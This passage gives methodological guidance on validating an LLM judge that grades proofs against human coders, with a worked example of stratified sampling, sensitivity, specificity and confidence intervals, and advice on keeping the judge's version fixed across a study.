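Before using a model in place of human coders, researchers should check it on a sample of the texts it will score. Two people should each code the sample without seeing the model's labels, and resolve their disagreements. Researchers can then compare the kappa between the model and each person with the kappa between the two people.

The model should receive the same reference solutions as the human coders and the same codebook, including the threshold and the rules for skipped steps. It should also have the same marks to choose from. Researchers should adjust the prompt on texts outside the validation sample, because a prompt tuned on that sample will look better than it is.

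A random sample may contain too few texts of one kind, so it helps to sample separately from each of the model's labels. For example, if the model passes 400 of 1,000 proofs, people could read 100 of the passes and 100 of the failures.

| Judge's label | Share of all proofs | Proofs people read | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 100 | 80 |
| Incorrect | 60% | 100 | 5 |

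The estimated accuracy is 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 35%, compared with the judge's 40%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.32/0.35, or 91%, and its specificity is 0.57/0.65, or 88%. Both calculations weight the two groups by their share of all proofs. Without the weights, the sensitivity would be 94% and the specificity 83%.

The 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 31% to 39%. If people had labelled 200 random proofs without using the judge, it would have run from about 28% to 42%. Getting the narrower interval without the judge would take more than 500 random proofs labelled by people, so even a mediocre judge can save a lot of reading. The interval doesn't account for errors in the human labels, which need to be checked separately.

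A study that compares models should repeat this check for each one, because the judge's error rates can differ from model to model. With five models, people would have to read 1,000 proofs, which may cost more than the study can afford. A smaller check of each model can still reveal a large difference like the one between Mistral and Gemini in *GTBench*.

The judge must also stay the same throughout the study. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 scored the same proofs 0.34 points higher on average than Gemini 3.1 did, using the same marking schemes. Replacing the judge halfway through could therefore create a difference in scores between two equally good models. Researchers should record the judge's exact version and repeat the validation if that version changes.

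If a model serves as the second coder, two people should still label some of the texts, so that readers can compare the agreement between people with the agreement between a person and the model. If the model only flags errors, coders can record one label before they see the flags and another afterwards. A third person can then review the changed labels and count the real errors that the flags exposed and the sound proofs that coders rejected because of the flags.
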